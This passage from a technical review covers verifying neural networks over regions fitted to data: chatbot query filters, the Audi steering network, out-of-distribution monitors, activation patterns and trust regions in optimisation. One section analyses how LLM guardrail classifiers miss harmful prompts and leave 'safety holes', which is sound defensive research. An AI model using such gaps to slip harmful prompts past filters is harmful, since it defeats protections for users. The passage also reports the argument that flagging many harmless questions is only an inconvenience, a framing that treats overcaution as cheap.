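| Cubes of radius 0.005 | 0.01 | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |

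The percentages for clusters are tiny in absolute terms. On the robot data they amount to about one proved box in each case.

The second-to-last row covers *variant boxes*, each fitted to one question and several variants of it. In the table, the variants for the robot boxes are made with word-level changes and those for the medical boxes with Polyjuice.

### The trade-off between proof and containment

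ERAN never verifies the shrunk box, which contains the most variants, but it verifies most of the cubes of radius 0.005, which contain almost none. Choosing by proof rate alone would therefore mean choosing the tiny cubes, which Casadio and colleagues describe as "mathematically sound but pragmatically useless".

The trade-off is unavoidable when one region contains another, because a proof on the larger region also covers the smaller one. Each cube of radius 0.005 lies inside the cube of radius 0.05 around the same question, and the figures change as expected.

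ERAN fails to verify 11% of the tiny cubes, and most of these probably surround questions that the classifier gets wrong. In a later experiment on the same kind of embeddings, the baseline classifier missed a similar share of the positive robot questions in the test set, about 9%.

The trade-off does not always hold for regions that are not nested. The variant boxes around the robot questions have almost the same average volume as the cubes of radius 0.05, yet they contain more variants, and ERAN proved more of the boxes than of the cubes. Marabou, a more precise verifier, proved 11.69% of the boxes and 1.79% of the cubes. As with the medical questions, the shape of the boxes probably explains the difference.

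The gain in containment is modest on the robot data and practically zero on the medical data. Part of the gain may come from testing the box on sentences that were also used to build it. Some rewordings, such as changing a verb to the past tense, usually have only one possible result, so the program can produce the same sentence for both steps.

### What the containment figures count

The containment figures in the table count every box, proved or not. The shrunk box, for example, scores 50.91% although no verifier proved anything about it. The user needs the share of variants in proved boxes, which Casadio and colleagues don't report for these regions.

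We can estimate it by multiplying the proof rate by the containment. This assumes that proved boxes contain as many variants on average as unproved ones. The estimate could be too high, because proved boxes are probably smaller, or too low, because a variant in several overlapping boxes needs only one of them to have a proof.

On the robot data, ERAN's proofs would then cover about 0.9% of the variants with the variant boxes and about 1.7% with the tiny cubes, even though the variant boxes contain 24 times as many variants. Marabou's proofs on the variant boxes would cover about 5.6%.

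In a final experiment, Casadio and colleagues counted only the question variants inside proved boxes. They built each box from up to 16 variants of one question, including up to five rewordings by the chatbot Vicuna. The share of variants counted changes with the classifier although the boxes stay the same, which could not happen if all boxes were included. In the best results, Marabou proved 73.47% of the medical boxes, containing 70.6% of the medical variants, and 21.89% of the robot boxes, containing 21.65% of the robot variants. The study takes this as evidence that the method generalises well.

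However, these percentages seem to come from the variants that the boxes were built around. The test counts 44,013 robot variants and 15,530 medical ones, exactly the numbers generated for fitting the boxes. Vicuna did not return the same number of rewordings for every question, so a fresh set would be unlikely to match both totals. By construction, a box contains the variants it was fitted to. That explains why the containment follows the proof rate so closely, and means the 70.6% does not estimate how many new medical questions have a guarantee.

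Counting the test questions inside the verified boxes would give such an estimate. Casadio and colleagues made this kind of count in 2022 and found that one box contained 74% of the positive test questions. The follow-up does not report the figure for boxes around individual questions.

### Training the classifier on the boxes

A verifier can prove more boxes if the classifier has learned to give the right answer throughout them. Casadio and colleagues adapted *projected gradient descent*, a standard method for training networks to withstand small malicious changes to their inputs, and applied it to each training question.

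1. Start from a point in the question's box.
2. Move the point in the direction that increases the classifier's error.
3. If the point has left the box, move it back to the nearest point inside, and repeat.
4. Adjust the classifier's weights so that it gets the final point right.

The standard method uses a cube and takes steps of the same size in every coordinate. The new version makes each step proportional to the width of the box in that coordinate, because a fitted box can be much wider in some directions than in others.

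Training this way raised Marabou's proof rate for the variant boxes from 11.69% to 45.12% on the robot data and from 61.57% to 82.24% on the medical data. Test accuracy fell by about one percentage point. For the medical boxes, the strongest verifier tested, α,β-CROWN, had a proof rate of 88.41%.

The next table applies the earlier rough estimate to Marabou's results.

| Regions | Boxes proved | Variants in any box | Rough share of variants in a proved box |
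|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, cubes of radius 0.05 | 1.79% | 38.47% | 0.7% |
| Robot, variant boxes | 11.69% | 47.67% | 5.6% |
| Robot, variant boxes after training | 45.12% | 47.67% | 22% |
| Medical, cubes of radius 0.05 | 37.96% | 28.49% | 11% |
| Medical, variant boxes | 61.57% | 28.74% | 18% |
| Medical, variant boxes after training | 82.24% | 28.74% | 24% |

Training changes the figure for the robot data most. For the medical data, the main obstacle is now that the boxes contain only 28.74% of the variants, so even a verifier that proved every box could cover no more than that.

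Simply adding the variants to the training data lowered the proof rate on the medical boxes from 61.57% to 38.22%, even though the classifier became more accurate on its training set. Extra examples train the classifier on more individual points, whereas the adapted method searches the space between them for mistakes.

Casadio and colleagues conclude that the fitted boxes play the key role in training, but the results support this only partly. A classifier trained on plain cubes of radius 0.05 reached 41.93% on the robot variant boxes, not far below the 45.12% from training on those boxes. On the medical boxes the difference was larger, 66.22% against 82.24%. With ERAN instead of Marabou, the cube-trained classifier did best on the medical variant boxes, so much of the benefit comes from training against any region of about the right size.

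Training did not help ERAN verify large boxes. After training, ERAN still verified none of the shrunk boxes and at most 6% of the boxes in any set of clusters. For the 100 robot clusters, training on the cluster boxes reduced the share verified from 1.33% to 0%.

### More proofs, more false alarms

A classifier that flags more sentences is easier to verify, and the final experiment shows how much this can cost. Training on the mixed boxes raised the share of positive robot questions that the classifier catches from 91.29% to 98.63%. Meanwhile its precision, the share of flagged sentences that really are positive, fell from 95.68% to 84.97%. (A footnote in the study swaps the definitions of these two measures, but the text uses them in the usual way.)

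The robot data set has the same number of sentences in each class, so we can convert these figures into false alarm rates. The untrained classifier flags about 4% of the negative questions and the trained one about 17%. For the largest embedding model, with 2.7 billion parameters, training raised the false alarm rate from about 3% to more than 50%.

False alarms may be tolerable in a filter that sends suspicious questions to a scripted answer. Casadio and colleagues argue that refusing a harmless question is an inconvenience, while missing a question that should be caught could break the law. On the medical data, precision fell only slightly, from 95.23% to 93.35%.

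### Embedding error

The follow-up also measures *embedding error*, the share of boxes that contain at least one embedded sentence of another class. Casadio and colleagues looked for such sentences among variants of the negative examples, 40,270 for the robot data and 12,709 for the medical data.

None of the proved medical boxes contained negative variants. In the worst case on the robot data, 3 of 3,400 boxes (0.09%) contained a total of 101 negative variants. One was "You a chump", a variant of "Are you a chump?", which is very close in form to "Are you a robot?".

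The 0.09% understates the error rate among boxes that carry a guarantee, because only proved boxes can count as errors but the study divides by all the boxes. Marabou proved about 744 of the 3,400, so the rate among proved boxes is about 0.4%. For the untrained classifier, it is 1 box out of about 87, or 1.1%. These rates are still small, and a user can delete the boxes counted as errors, but that does not help with sentences nobody has tested.

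The program that generates the variants can also introduce errors. Two annotators checked 290 pairs of original and altered sentences. Of 50 Vicuna rewordings of robot questions, one annotator judged that 20% no longer had the right label and the other 24%, and they often disagreed about which ones. Vicuna also rephrased "Hair loss!" as "Baldness is upon thee!", and turned a question about a missed menstrual period into a request for help finding it. A box containing such sentences extends towards embeddings with other meanings.

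To limit this, Casadio and colleagues discarded variants whose embeddings had a cosine similarity below 0.6 to the original's. The boxes shrank, and with retrained classifiers the proof rate rose from 15.92% to 21.89% on the robot data and from 70.61% to 73.47% on the medical data. The number of robot boxes with an embedding error rose from 1 to 3. The filter uses the same embedding model that places the sentences in the boxes, so it cannot detect sentences that the model misplaces.

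Marabou proved 59% of the medical boxes for the untrained classifier with Sentence-BERT embeddings, and only 11–13% with embeddings from two larger GPT-based models. The study attributes the difference to volume, as the GPT boxes are more than 10⁵⁰ times larger. But volume depends on the scale of the vectors, so comparing volumes would require scaling the embeddings to a common size.

### Training on boxes outside language

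In 2025, Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues extended the training method to properties more complicated than requiring a particular label. Their software converts a logical condition on the output into a penalty, then searches a box for the point where the penalty is largest. They mention earlier uses of such boxes in language-model classifiers and security applications, but test the method on handwritten digits and a simulated gliding drone.

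For the digits, the requirement was that small changes to an image barely change the network's outputs. Under attack, an ordinarily trained network met this requirement for 0.49% of the test images. Training for the requirement raised this share to 92.38% and lowered accuracy from 99.30% to 96.96%.

The network shifts the drone's centre of mass to keep the drone on a straight path. One property requires the drone to pitch up when it is just above the path, moving fast and pitching down quickly. The share of attacked inputs that satisfied this property rose from 0% to 95.31%, while the typical error in the network's output grew from about 3% to about 10% of the output's range.

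These percentages come from searching for violations, not from a verifier, so they don't prove that the property holds anywhere. The boxes are also not fitted regions, since the digit boxes are small cubes around single images and the drone's boxes come from limits on physical quantities such as speed and angle. Some of the drone's original limits depend on its position, and Flinkow and colleagues acknowledge that a box with constant sides cannot express them.

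## Regions fitted inside the network: a driving system and language-model safety classifiers

Casadio and colleagues fitted their boxes to the output of an embedding model. A user can also fit boxes to the output of a late layer in a single network, so that the verifier analyses only the layers after it.

Fitting the region inside the network also often reduces the number of coordinates, since a camera image can have millions of pixels while a layer near the output often has far fewer neurons. The number doesn't always fall, though. The last hidden layer of the language model Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 coordinates, more than the 3,072 of a CIFAR photograph. Fitting the region there also avoids having to describe images or sentences with constraints, because the earlier layers have already turned each input into a vector.

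### Guaranteed sets and fitted sets

Cheng and colleagues wanted to prove claims such as "if the road bends to the right, the network never steers far to the left". Constraints on pixels can't express a right-hand bend, so they trained a second, small network to recognise one, using images labelled by people. This *characterizer* takes the values of the driving network's neurons at a late layer as input and outputs 1 if it detects a right-hand bend.

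As before, h(x) is the vector at that layer for an image x, and g is the rest of the network. The verifier searches for a vector z for which the characterizer outputs 1 and g(z) steers far to the left. If no such vector exists, the property holds for every image the characterizer classifies as a right-hand bend. The strength of this result depends on the set of vectors the verifier searched.

The safest choice is a set S that is guaranteed to contain h(x) for every possible image x. A verifier can compute one by starting from the full range of pixel values and bounding each layer in turn. A proof over S needs no checks on new images. But S is usually much too large, because the bounds are loose and S has to include the vectors h(x) of noise images.

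Cheng and colleagues therefore fit a smaller set to the vectors of the training images. A proof over this set applies to a new image x only if h(x) is in the set, so the car has to check this while driving and raise a warning if h(x) is outside.

Both proofs also depend on the characterizer, which Cheng and colleagues first assume makes no mistakes. They then let γ be the probability that an image shows a right-hand bend but the characterizer outputs 0. The proof does not cover these images, so the guarantee holds with probability 1 − γ. Cheng and colleagues also require the network to behave safely on any training images of this kind.

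This probability is taken over all images, so it can be high even when many right-hand bends have no guarantee. If 5% of images show right-hand bends and the characterizer misses a fifth of them, γ is 1% and the guarantee holds for 99% of images, but it doesn't cover a fifth of the right-hand bends. With a fitted set, the images outside it add to this gap.

### The Audi network

Audi developed the network as a standby for a conventional system that detects objects and lane markings. The network computes the next point to drive to and the car's orientation there. The data came from one section of the German A9 motorway and covered different weather conditions and lanes.

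The last layers contain only ReLU neurons and batch normalisation, which rescales and shifts each neuron's value. Cheng and colleagues could therefore write the problem as a *mixed-integer linear program*, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU neuron has a variable that is 0 or 1, depending on whether the neuron is on. The program describes the last layers exactly, so no false alarms come from approximating them.

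They proved that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends to the right. They could not prove that it never suggests steering straight ahead on such a road, and suspected that the network itself was the main reason.

The property may also be part of the problem. Roads range from straight to sharply curved, and the right steering command changes gradually with them, but the characterizer has to switch from 0 to 1 at some point. Just past that point, the road is almost straight, so steering almost straight is correct, and a good network could violate the property. The property about steering far left has a wide margin near the switch.

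Cheng and colleagues found that recording only each neuron's minimum and maximum often gave a box that was much too large, so in some cases they also recorded the smallest and largest difference between neighbouring neurons in the layer.

Suppose two neurons both range from 0 to 1 but never differ by more than 0.1. The box around their values is the unit square, which includes the point (0, 1). Limiting the difference to 0.1 leaves a diagonal strip with 19% of the square's area. A layer with d neurons has d − 1 neighbouring pairs, so limiting the difference within each pair adds only 2(d − 1) limits, which are quick to check while driving.

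The extra limits also exclude more real inputs. By the leave-one-out argument, at most 2d points can protrude from a box, but up to 4d − 2 can once the differences are limited too. This nearly doubles the upper bound on the miss rate, so the car may raise more warnings. Neurons in a fully connected layer have no natural order, so the choice of neighbouring pairs is arbitrary.

A late layer may lack the information that a property depends on. Cheng and colleagues trained a characterizer to detect traffic in the adjacent lanes, but it did little better than random guessing. They explain that a network with few outputs tends to discard information it doesn't need to compute them. An earlier layer may retain more information, but using it gives the verifier more layers to analyse.

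The Audi case shows that the method can prove a useful property of an industrial network, but not how often it succeeds, because Cheng and colleagues tested one network and gave one example of a proof and one of a failure. They also don't report what share of new images fell inside the fitted set. A car on a different road might raise warnings constantly, and the proof would not apply to any of the images that triggered them.

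### Boxes that detect unfamiliar inputs

The membership test is useful even without a proof. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) used it in *Outside the Box* to detect kinds of images that a classifier had not seen in training. A classifier must assign every image to one of its known classes, and it may do so with high confidence even when none is right.

For each class, they collected the late-layer vectors of the training images that the network classified correctly. They clustered the vectors with k-means, adding clusters until the improvement became small, and fitted a box to each cluster. When the network assigns a new image to a class, the monitor accepts the answer if the image's vector lies in one of that class's boxes and raises a warning otherwise.

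They tested this on images of handwritten digits, clothing and German traffic signs, and on CIFAR-10 photographs. Each time, they trained the network on some of the classes and then showed it images of all of them. On the digits, clustering took about 160 seconds, fitting the boxes to up to 60,000 images took 8 seconds, and checking 10,000 new images took 2 seconds.

A false warning occurs when the network correctly classifies an image that lies outside the boxes, so the rate of false warnings is closely related to the miss rate. The traffic signs had fewer than 1,000 training images per class, which Henzinger and colleagues found too few, so they used fewer clusters and made the boxes 10% larger. For the digits, with five known classes, enlarging the boxes by 9% was enough to remove every false warning. They found this value on the test images, so new images might still cause false warnings.

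They compared boxes with *octagons*, which also limit the sum and difference of every pair of neurons. The last hidden layer of their digit network has 40 neurons, so a box there has 80 limits and an octagon has 3,200. With 6,000 training images in a class and one shape per class, the leave-one-out upper bound on the miss rate is 1.3% for the box and 53% for the octagon. Octagons exclude more unfamiliar images than boxes do, but they can also exclude more familiar ones.

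In the experiment, boxes at four layers detected more unfamiliar images than octagons at one layer and raised fewer false warnings. The comparison favours the boxes because they used more layers, but they still took only 2 seconds, compared with 121 for the octagons.

### Boxes around harmful prompts

Companies use *guardrail classifiers* to detect harmful messages to and from chatbots. People usually test these classifiers by trying to get harmful messages past them, which can't rule out attacks that nobody tried. Kezins and colleagues looked for a guarantee by fitting regions to the vectors of known harmful prompts, as described earlier, and checking whether the classifier flags every point in those regions.

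The three classifiers were based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B and trained on AEGIS 2.0, a general collection of safe and unsafe messages. The regions came from 10,000 harmful examples in ToxiGen, a collection of machine-generated hate speech. To test the fit, 100 of these were held out, along with 100 harmless ones.

Each classifier ends with one linear layer, which computes z = w·x + b from the last hidden vector x. The *sigmoid* function 1/(1 + e^(−z)) then turns z into a score between 0 and 1, and the classifier flags the message if the score is above a threshold τ. Since the sigmoid increases with z, this happens exactly when z > ln(τ/(1 − τ)). For τ = 0.8, z has to exceed about 1.39.

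The verifier therefore only has to compute the smallest value of z on the region. Because z is linear, the rule for boxes given earlier computes this value exactly, and rotating the weights along with the data extends the rule to rotated boxes, so the verifier always reaches a definite answer.

Before verifying anything, Kezins and colleagues measured how many of the 100 held-out harmful prompts fell inside the boxes. A single rotated box contained 83% of them for GPT-2 but only 23% for Llama. The researchers conclude that harmful prompts are spread over a wide, scattered region in Llama.

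The number of coordinates may be enough to explain why the box misses more new prompts for Llama than for GPT-2. The smallest GPT-2 model has 768 coordinates and Llama has 4,096. By the leave-one-out argument, a box around 9,900 points misses on average at most 16% of new points with 768 coordinates and at most 83% with 4,096. The measured miss rates, 17% and 77%, are close to these limits, although the limits don't strictly apply because the same prompts determined the rotation. Llama would need about 53,000 prompts to have the same limit as GPT-2.

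With one rotated box per HDBSCAN cluster, the share of held-out harmful prompts inside the boxes fell from 83% to about 61% for GPT-2. For Llama it rose slightly, to at most 28%. BERT's boxes contained fewer harmful prompts after clustering but still excluded nearly all the harmless ones.

The paper also reports a precision for each region, which is 56% for the single GPT-2 box. It defines precision as the share of harmless prompts that the region excludes, which would mean that 44 of the 100 harmless prompts are inside the box. If 56% is instead precision in the usual sense, the share of prompts inside the box that are harmful, then about 65 harmless prompts are inside. In either case, a proof that a classifier flags everything in this box would count against the classifier, because it would show that the classifier flags at least 44% of the harmless prompts.

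### Why every box had a counterexample

Kezins and colleagues tried two thresholds for each classifier. The "optimal" threshold maximizes the share of harmful prompts flagged minus the share of harmless prompts flagged. The "pessimistic" threshold is the lowest score of any harmful prompt in their test set of 100, so the classifier flags all the harmful prompts in that set. The two thresholds are the same for Llama.

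The verifier found a counterexample for each of the three classifiers, with a single box and with clustered boxes, at both thresholds. Kezins and colleagues call these safety holes. To find out what caused them, they ran the classifiers on the 10,000 harmful prompts. The lowest scores were 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, all below the classifiers' lowest thresholds of 0.13, 0.15 and 0.80 respectively.

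These scores confirm that the classifiers miss some real harmful prompts. They also make verifying the single box unnecessary, because the box contains all 10,000 prompts and one misclassified prompt makes the property false. Such a prompt was almost certain to exist. If the 100 test prompts are a random sample of the 10,000, there is a 99% chance that another prompt scores lower than all of them.

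When the classifier is a linear layer, it flags every point in the convex hull exactly when it flags every prompt used to build the hull, so a proof over the hull adds nothing to testing those prompts.

A box is stricter than this, and a proof over it could fail even if the classifier flagged every prompt. Suppose the vectors are Gaussian and z depends equally on all directions of the box, measured in standard deviations. Then the lowest z in the box is √d times as far below the average as the lowest z among the prompts. This factor is about 28 with 768 coordinates and 64 with 4,096. With 768 coordinates, the average z of harmful prompts would have to be about 107 standard deviations above the threshold for a proof to succeed. The factor is smaller if z depends mostly on a few directions.

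It's less clear what the counterexamples in the clustered boxes mean. HDBSCAN leaves out isolated prompts, which may include the ones with the lowest scores, so a counterexample in these boxes could be a real prompt or a point in an empty corner of the box. Kezins and colleagues report one result for each set of boxes, not the share of boxes that passed. Some boxes may have been verified, and a user could have kept those.

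### A Gaussian mixture instead of a region

Kezins and colleagues also replaced the region with a probability distribution. They fitted a *Gaussian mixture*, a weighted sum of K Gaussian distributions, to the harmful vectors. Each Gaussian has its own weight π, mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. They then computed the probability that the classifier flags a vector drawn from this mixture.

This calculation is also exact, because a linear function of a Gaussian vector is Gaussian. For one component, z has mean w·μ + b and variance wᵀΣw, so the probability that the classifier flags the vector is

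Φ((w·μ + b − ln(τ/(1 − τ))) / √(wᵀΣw)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The answer for the whole mixture is the weighted average over its components.

The next table compares these probabilities with the classifiers' results on the 100 harmful and 100 harmless test prompts. The share of harmless prompts flagged is calculated from the precision and recall that Kezins and colleagues report.

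| Classifier | Threshold | Harmful vectors flagged, according to the mixture | Harmful test prompts flagged | Harmless test prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 55% | 86% | 6% |
| BERT | 0.13 | 100% | 100% | 59% |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 90% | 85% | 25% |
| GPT-2 | 0.15 | 98% | 100% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 80% | 100% | 3% |

Kezins and colleagues call the mixture probabilities certificates. They are exact for the fitted mixture, but they apply to real prompts only if the mixture describes those prompts accurately. For BERT and Llama, the mixture's predictions differ greatly from the results on the test prompts. If Llama flagged only 80% of harmful prompts, as the mixture predicts, the chance that it would flag all 100 test prompts would be about 2 in 10 billion. Choosing the threshold on the same prompts can't explain a gap of this size. Either the mixture describes the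 scores poorly or the test prompts differ from the others.

Kezins and colleagues could have avoided this problem by counting how many of the 10,000 prompts used to fit BERT's mixture scored above the threshold. They already had the scores, and a count doesn't require assuming that z is Gaussian. The mixture has only one component, so its mean and variance for z are those of these prompts.

Another weakness of the mixture for Llama is that it ignores all correlations between coordinates. Kezins and colleagues used diagonal covariance matrices because 10,000 prompts are too few to fit three components with full ones. A full matrix for 4,096 coordinates contains about 8.4 million different numbers, and each component needs more than 4,096 data points for its matrix to have an inverse. Kezins and colleagues acknowledge that using diagonal matrices may misstate how widely harmful prompts are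 spread. Correlations can make z vary more or less than a diagonal matrix implies, so the 80% could be too high or too low.

The lower thresholds improve the guarantee but cause the classifiers to flag many harmless prompts. Kezins and colleagues point out that BERT's probability rises from 55% to 100% at the pessimistic threshold. But at that threshold BERT also flags 59% of the harmless prompts, and GPT-2 flags 83%.

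To test how well the mixtures fit, they also defined a region by cutting off the lowest 5% of the mixture's density. For Llama with diagonal matrices, this region contained up to 97% of held-out harmful prompts, compared with 23% for the box. The expected figure is about 95% if the mixture generalises to new prompts. Full matrices excluded more harmless prompts but also more harmful ones.

Kezins and colleagues conclude that good test results don't guarantee safety and that testing can't replace verification. Their evidence supports the first claim, though the most direct evidence is itself a test, on 10,000 prompts. They concede that their regions cover only toxic speech, so there is no guarantee for other harms, such as help with weapons. They also concede that they verified only the last layer and that boxes fit poorly in many dimensions. They used their own classifiers, so the results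 don't directly measure the filters that companies use.

A proof also adds little when the last layer is linear. The classifier flags exactly the vectors in the half-space z > ln(τ/(1 − τ)), so running it is enough to check whether a vector lies there. It is harder to determine which prompts the earlier layers map into that half-space, and those layers remain unverified.

### On/off patterns of neurons

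A region can also specify which neurons are on instead of the values they take. Geng and colleagues proposed this in 2023 to cover more than small balls around single images. Their *neural activation pattern* for a class lists some neurons that must be on (have positive output) and some that must be off, while the rest can be either. The verification domain is the set of all inputs that produce this pattern.

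The pattern comes from training images. A neuron is listed as "on" if it is on for at least a share δ of the class's images, and as "off" if it is on for at most a share 1 − δ. At δ = 1, the pattern includes only neurons in the same state for every image. Lowering δ adds neurons, which makes the region smaller.

The table shows how many of the 10,000 MNIST test images follow the pattern of their own digit, and how many times an image follows the pattern of a different digit.

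| δ | Follow their own digit's pattern | Follow another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9,749 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 2,924 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 778 | 0 |

At δ = 0.99, each neuron in a pattern is in its listed state for at least 99% of the training images, but only 78% of the test images match the whole pattern. Each pattern contains more than 700 neurons, and an image is excluded if even one of them is in a different state.

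Unlike boxes and hulls, these regions don't have to be convex in the input space, so they can follow curved data. But the on/off states don't record size. In the four-point example, the two neurons that respond to negative inputs are off at both (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the other two neurons are each on at only one of the points. The region for this pair is therefore the whole quarter of the plane where both coordinates are at least 0. It includes the origin, where the output is 0, so the property that the output is at least 0.5 fails.

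Patterns work better for questions about which class scores highest. For the digit 1 with δ = 0.99, the verifier Marabou proved that the network classifies every possible image with this pattern as a 1. The pattern covers 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1, or 84%. With δ = 1, it covers 99%, but Marabou found counterexamples even within a distance of 0.2 from one training image.

Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, avoid much of this trade-off. They start with the pattern for δ = 0.99 and go through its neurons one at a time. If Marabou can still prove the property without the condition on a neuron, they remove that condition, which enlarges the region. If the proof fails or takes longer than five minutes, they keep the condition.

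| Digit | Neurons in the pattern, before and after | Test images covered, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 751 → 480 | 71.5% → 98.8% |
| 1 | 745 → 491 | 70.1% → 98.6% |
| 4 | 712 → 506 | 75.2% → 97.5% |

The starting coverage for the digit 1 is lower than the 84% from 2023, and the follow-up doesn't explain the difference. The test images weren't used to choose the neurons, so the final figures are fair estimates for new images from the same source. No fitted region described so far has combined a proof with such high coverage.

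The method took 751 calls to the verifier for the digit 0. A faster version, which removes randomly chosen groups of neurons, needed 33 calls, but its pattern covered 93.0% of the test images. The enlarged regions have an estimated 10⁶ to 10⁹ times the volume of the original ones. Since the images have 784 pixels, even a factor of 10⁹ corresponds to only about 2.7% more width per pixel.

The proof is less useful than its coverage suggests, because checking whether an image follows the pattern requires running the network, which already gives the label. The theorem's practical value is that nobody can alter an image of a 0 to get a different label without breaking the pattern, which a monitor could detect. The region also contains images that look nothing like a 0, and the guaranteed label is wrong for these.

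For larger networks, the patterns can so far be used only as monitors. In the follow-up, researchers examined fully connected layers of VGG-19, an older image classifier. These layers have 8,192 neurons, too many for Marabou to handle, so the researchers estimated patterns without a proof. They tested the patterns on altered images that the network misclassified, and the patterns rejected every one. However, each pattern covered only about 40% of the training images of its class. The attacks were standard ones for changing the label, and an attacker who knew the pattern could also try to make the altered images match it.

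## Experiments in optimisation over trained models

Engineers often use a trained model to search for the best input, such as the engine settings with the lowest predicted emissions. Verification involves nearly the same computation. To prove that a network's output is at least 0.5 on a region R, a verifier can minimise the output over R, as an optimiser would, and check that the minimum is at least 0.5. Shi and colleagues call verification a closely related research area, and researchers in both fields often write the network as a mixed-integer program.

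When the true function is known, optimisation experiments also let researchers measure the model's error at the point the search returns, which verification experiments usually do not.

### Why the search ends where the model is wrong

Suppose 1,000 candidate inputs have the same true value, and the model's errors on them are independent and Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The lowest prediction will on average be about 3.2 below the true value, although the average error is 0. A search for the minimum picks the inputs that the model underestimates most. Models also tend to make larger errors far from their training data, so the search often ends there. Off-distribution counterexamples arise for a similar reason, because a verifier looks for the lowest score in the region.

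Shi and colleagues trained a neural network to predict critics' wine scores from chemical measurements, then searched for the wine with the highest predicted score. Wines with higher acidity normally have a lower pH, but the search returned one with high acidity and a high pH. When they limited the search to a region fitted to the data, the result was consistent with the chemistry.

Optimisation researchers use the terms *trust region* and *validity domain* for a region fitted to training data to mark where a model's predictions are valid. According to *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning*, Pierre Courrieu was the first to use the convex hull as such a region for a neural network, in 1994.

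### An engine with negative emissions

In *Modeling Design and Control Problems Involving Neural Network Surrogates*, Yang, Balaprakash and Leyffer (2021) looked for the engine and driving style with the lowest emissions on a 25-minute trip. Simulating even a short drive can take hours, so they used a neural network trained on 64 trips, with one observation per second. Its inputs are the fuel injected, the engine speed and the compression ratio, and it predicts nitrogen oxide, carbon monoxide and torque. The optimiser chose fuel and speed for each of the 1,500 seconds and one compression ratio for the whole trip, and the engine had to deliver a prescribed torque throughout.

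In an early version of the optimisation without hull constraints, the best design was an engine with negative predicted emissions. Yang and colleagues then compared a box and a convex hull fitted to the training data, using a network with one hidden layer of 16 neurons. With the box, the optimiser chose combinations of fuel and speed for which there were no data, and the predicted emissions were again negative. With the convex hull, the chosen combinations looked like the training data.

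The network has only three inputs, so a box can cause this problem even in low dimensions. Here the hull fills a sliver of the box, and the optimiser found the network's errors outside the hull.

The hull could also exclude the engine with the lowest actual emissions, if that engine is unlike any in the data. Yang and colleagues point out that finding that engine would require running the simulation at the proposed solution, adding the result to the training data, and repeating the search.

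### Choosing food baskets

Maragno and colleagues measured the effect of the hull in a study based on the World Food Programme's food aid. Each basket is a list of the amounts of 25 foods. A simulator scored the palatability of 121,589 baskets from 0 (inedible) to 1, and several kinds of model learned to predict the score. For each of 100 sets of costs, the optimiser searched for the cheapest basket that met the nutritional requirements and had a predicted score of at least 0.5. The simulator then calculated the basket's true score.

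In the table, the typical error is the square root of the mean squared error that they report.

| Model | Typical error on held-out baskets | On chosen baskets, no hull | On chosen baskets, with hull | Solving time, no hull | Solving time, with hull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.003 s | 1.8 s |
| Random forest | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.25 s | 30 s |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.5 s | 60 s |
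| Neural network | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 15 s | 28 s |

Without the convex hull, the neural network's error was about seven times as large on the baskets the optimiser chose as on held-out baskets. The other models' errors were about 0.5, so many baskets with an acceptable predicted score were probably close to inedible. With the hull, the errors were roughly the same as on held-out baskets.

The hull takes more time because of its many weights. *Column selection*, described earlier, avoids most of them by adding data points only as needed. To choose the next point, the solver makes one pass through the data, using a linear function to estimate how much each unused point could improve the solution. Maragno and colleagues tested the method on problems with up to 20 variables and 500,000 points, starting from 100 points. Column selection works directly only for convex problems. A ReLU network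 in a mixed-integer program needs variables that are 0 or 1, so column selection would have to run inside a branch-and-bound search.

For such problems they instead divided the data with k-means and solved a separate problem on each cluster's hull, in parallel. With 50 clusters and gradient-boosted trees, this reduced the solving time by 89.2%, and the best basket cost on average less than 0.25% more than the one found with a single hull. This method excludes mixtures of baskets from different clusters, but such mixtures were rarely much cheaper in this problem.

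### Is the hull too small?

Maragno and colleagues accept Balestriero and co-workers' argument that models of high-dimensional data usually make predictions outside the hull. A trust region limited to the hull might then exclude good solutions where the model is still accurate.

Their second case study, on chemotherapy for stomach cancer, shows how strict the hull can be. They had data on 320 patient groups from clinical trials up to 2008 and wanted to choose treatments for 96 groups from later trials. The data included the year of each study, so a hull fitted to all the variables would have excluded every new group. They therefore fitted the hull only to the 84 variables that describe the treatment.

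For each drug, one of these variables is 1 if the patients receive it and 0 if they don't. An average of zeros and ones equals 0 or 1 only if all the averaged values are the same. A valid treatment in the hull must therefore be an average of treatments with the same combination of drugs, and the optimiser can change only the doses. For some groups, no treatment in the hull met the limits on side effects. This probably happened for 11 of the 96 groups, since the percentages in the results fit a total of 85.

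One response is to enlarge the hull by a margin ε, as described earlier. Maragno and colleagues tried values of ε from 0 to 0.8 on a simplified food problem, using a decision tree to predict palatability and averaging over 200 sets of costs. The cost fell as ε grew. The average true palatability stayed around the required 0.5 until ε reached about 0.25, so the model remained usable slightly outside the hull.

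### Including the outputs in the hull

*An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024, revised 2025) builds a convex hull from the vectors (p, y), where p is a training point and y is its observed output. An input x is allowed only if x together with the model's prediction for x lies in this *extended hull*. This excludes inputs whose predictions are out of line with the data. The extended hull never allows an input outside the ordinary hull of the training points, so it doesn't answer the objection that the ordinary hull is too small.

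The paper illustrates this with the function (x − 1.75)², which has its minimum at 1.75. The data are its values at 1, 1.75, 2.25 and 3, and the model is the best-fitting line, about 0.5x − 0.41. On the ordinary hull, the interval from 1 to 3, the line is lowest at x = 1, where it predicts 0.09 but the true value is 0.56.

In the plane of x and y, the extended hull is the quadrilateral with the four data points as its corners. At x = 1 it contains only the observed value 0.56, not the prediction 0.09. The lowest point of the line inside the quadrilateral is at x = 1.375, where the prediction is 0.28 and the true value is 0.14. The prediction error falls from 0.47 to 0.14, and the chosen x is closer to 1.75. But the predicted minimum rises from 0.09 to 0.28, further from the true minimum of 0.

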